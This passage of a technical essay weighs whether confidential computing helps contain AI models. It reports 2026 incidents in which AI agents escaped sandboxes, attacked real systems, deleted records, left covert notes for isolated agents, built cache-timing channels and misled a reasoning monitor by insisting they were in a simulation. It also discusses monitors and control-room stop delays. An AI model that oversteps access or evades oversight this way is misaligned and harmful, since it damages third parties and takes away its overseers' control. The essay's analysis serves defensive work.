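Apple includes the host's software in the trusted computing base, which is unusual because vendors sell confidential computing on the ground that it removes that software. Apple counts every component as trusted, from the firmware through the host's operating system to the application, and applies its inspection and access rules to all of them. One reason it gives is side channels. An attacker can't easily use a host for an attack like TDXRay if it runs only published software and nobody can log in to it. Google Cloud describes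 the host's software as open source and developed jointly with Apple.

PCC also has some protection against stolen attestation keys. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which serves much the same purpose as Sakurai's ownership certificates. Attestation must also use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. An attacker who extracted an Intel key from a server at home, as in TEE.fail, should therefore lack the second signature, and the server would not be in the ledger.

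Other measures are designed to help in case an intruder gets into the serving software anyway. A separate process reads each request's raw network data, so a malformed request does not reach the rest of the software directly. Apple replaces the shared inference software after a short time, which should evict anyone who has taken it over. The server's attested keys stay in a separate confidential virtual machine (CVM) that receives no outside input.

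Outsiders can check much of Apple's system. Apple promises to publish every binary, supply research tools, and give researchers in its bounty programme access to live servers in a research mode. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, and researchers who inspect the published binaries have a chance of finding any approved version that copies users' requests. However, the Google Cloud version began as a preview. Apple planned to add protections gradually over the summer and publish the detailed security guide later in the year.

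Apple's design mainly shields the workload from its operators. Replacing the inference software and isolating the keys would also hinder a hostile model, so the design provides a little confinement. But Apple's announcement describes no monitor that checks what the model writes or which tools it calls, so if the model gave a user dangerous advice, PCC would deliver it privately.

### Google's and Meta's services

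Google's Private AI Compute lets phones use larger models that run on Google's TPUs. Google intends the service for data previously processed only on the device, such as audio, encrypted messages and screen contents. It promises to extend the device's privacy protections to the cloud.

The Hacker News (2025) lists the main protections. Google encrypts the servers' memory and allows no shell access, so administrators cannot log in to the TPU platform and run commands. Relays run by other companies hide the user's IP address. Anonymous tokens separate user authorization from the processing of requests.

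Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine its Private AI Compute system in 2025. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes the scope as "selected aspects" of the system. InfoQ (2025) lists three: the overall architecture, the library that sets up encrypted sessions, and the relay. The list does not include the TPU hardware or the software that runs the model. The assessment itself, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), includes the usual disclaimer that such work does not guarantee a system's security.

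The auditors found a timing side channel in the relay that could, under certain conditions, reveal which user had sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because many people use the service at once and their traffic adds noise. This is reasonable for a single request, but an attacker who watched the same person for months could average much of the noise away.

Google also keeps users' data in separate virtual machines so that a break-in does not spread. This comes close to confinement because it should limit a compromised model's access to other people's data, but it does not limit what the model outputs to its own user.

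Meta says it cannot read the AI requests that WhatsApp users send through a system called Private Processing. This is also a promise about the operator, so it would still hold if the model broke every rule its makers had set.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

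In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

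The test environment belonged to Irregular, according to the first report that Anthropic published in July. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, had worked with Anthropic to write the reference design for confidential inference, so both companies were expert at protecting a model's weights inside a secure environment. The mistake was in keeping the test off the internet, which is a separate engineering problem.

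Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. It missed the fourth, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. These searches were possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. The operator of a service that deletes everything after each request, as Apple promises for PCC, could not search past activity this way.

A separate incident in the same period had a different cause. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

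### OpenAI's two escapes

In July, OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes through a service they were allowed to use. The sandboxes had no internet access, but the models could fetch software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network that did. OpenAI recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to send requests outside. They also left notes there for other agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from, making the service a storage channel in Lampson's terms.

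The agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant these observations were.

The second escape, on 20 September, was smaller. An agent in training had to answer a question with a search tool, and it sent queries to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service, which normally translates website names into network addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Diario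 TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* adds that the automatic stop failed and someone had to cancel the run by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

### What protected hardware would have changed

The judgements that follow are inferences from the companies' accounts, not findings of theirs.

A confidential GPU alone would not have prevented any of these incidents. In each one, the model sent requests over a network connection available to its tools, and confidential mode does not restrict a workload's connections.

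Key release could do more for containment if it depended on the machine's network settings. The key service would release the key to the weights only after receiving an attestation report with approved settings, such as a particular set of firewall rules or no network device at all. A machine with an open connection would have the wrong measurement, so the service would withhold the key and the model would not start.

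This works only if the attestation report comes from the right machine. An agent's model runs on a GPU server, but its commands may run in a sandbox on another machine. In Anthropic's tests, another company had built the sandbox. Even a flawless report from the GPU server would not describe the sandbox's connections. The sandbox would also have to attest, and the model's server would have to refuse to work with any sandbox that failed the check.

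The approved settings also have to be correct. A matching hash proves that a machine uses the settings someone approved, but if those settings include a faulty firewall rule, the hash will still match. Attestation would therefore have caught the mistake in Anthropic's tests if the environment had departed from its approved settings, but not if those settings were wrong.

A simple connection test could catch both kinds of mistake. Before the key service released the key, an attested program in the sandbox would try to reach several outside addresses, and the service would withhold the key if the program reached any of them. The connection in Anthropic's tests was open, so the program would very probably have found it. It would have missed the DNS route in OpenAI's September incident unless its programmers had thought to try it. It would also miss a connection that someone opened later, which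 matters when a run lasts up to 34 hours.

| Incident | Confidential GPU alone | Approved network settings required for the key | What would have stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four incidents | No effect | Probably prevents them, if the sandbox attests and the approved settings are correct | The models' readiness to attack real systems |
| OpenAI, July | Does not prevent the escape; might protect other workloads | No effect, because the package service was permitted | The unknown flaws in that service |
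| OpenAI, September | No effect | Prevents it only if the approved settings already restrict DNS | The delay in stopping the run |
| UK AI Security Institute | No effect | No effect, because the access was deliberate | The model's conduct online |

In the July incident, agents had administrator access to a cluster, which put them in the position of a hostile host. This is the one event that confidential computing is well suited to address. If the other workloads on that cluster had run in CVMs, the agents could not simply have read their memory. Key release could also have kept encrypted weights unusable to the agents, as long as they could not change the key service's policy. OpenAI's response included tighter control of access to model weights.

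No hardware setting would have changed how the models behaved once they were online. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Before acting, both newer models correctly stated that their environment was simulated, so the figures are an uncertain guide to what they would do on the real internet.

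Anthropic also ran its monitors on the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour. But a set of monitors that examine a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too. Running these monitors in a protected environment would have prevented tampering but not this error. An attested record of the sandbox's network connections might have helped more, by giving them evidence that didn't depend on the model's account.

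### OpenAI's containment since the summer

OpenAI concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes frontier training with no live internet access and three layers of isolation. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its workload from the computer it runs on, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Models still need to practise searching and browsing, so OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

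The isolation is not complete, because after July OpenAI kept some connections to outside services for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the system, and they found flaws in almost every one of those services that gave limited internet access.

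The attacking models also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to communicate between machines that were supposed to be separate. One model altered the contents of a processor's cache, and the other timed how long data took to load. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, covers these results and the new defences. Researchers had built covert channels of this kind by hand on shared servers, but here the senders and receivers were models. As with those earlier channels, separate hardware for each model would be a better defence than confidential mode.

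OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and contributed repairs to open-source projects including the Linux kernel and gVisor, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Edgeless Systems builds its GPU sandbox on gVisor, so confidential services may benefit from these repairs. Diario TI cites a Reuters report that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

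Monitoring is the other main defence during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a system with several stages. Small detectors examine the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. In confidential mode, these detectors would have to run inside the CVM. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power of the workloads it covers, several times the performance a well-tuned GPU loses in confidential mode.

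OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that the company uses to stop a run. Every research workload in which a model produces output connects to this system, which halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay occurs because servers check whether they have permission to run the model and briefly cache the answer. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

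Control Room therefore resembles a short lease, because the model's output stops if Control Room fails, much as the proposed Guillotine machine would shut down if it lost its heartbeat signal. At Asad and Grunseid's rate of 5,717 tokens per second, one server could generate about 200,000 more tokens in 35 seconds, and 51 million in the two and a half hours that the September run continued. Research runs can be much larger than one server. For example, OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids.

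These restrictions are strictest during research. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets its own staff use it for practical work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. Models are therefore isolated while developers know least about them, and the isolation ends when they start to do useful work.

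OpenAI's three isolation layers do not include confidential GPUs. Anthropic's summary of its response mentions more thorough monitoring, hardened environments and new requirements for outside testers, but not confidential GPUs. There appears to be no public report of a laboratory using them to contain a model, although laboratories may use them to protect weights without announcing it. The omission is understandable because in these incidents the laboratories needed to see more of what their models were doing and to close connections, and confidential mode does neither.

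Attestation might find a use sooner than memory encryption. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A signed record of each machine's network settings would be better evidence for such a document than an engineer's statement that the cluster is offline, especially when another company runs the test environment.
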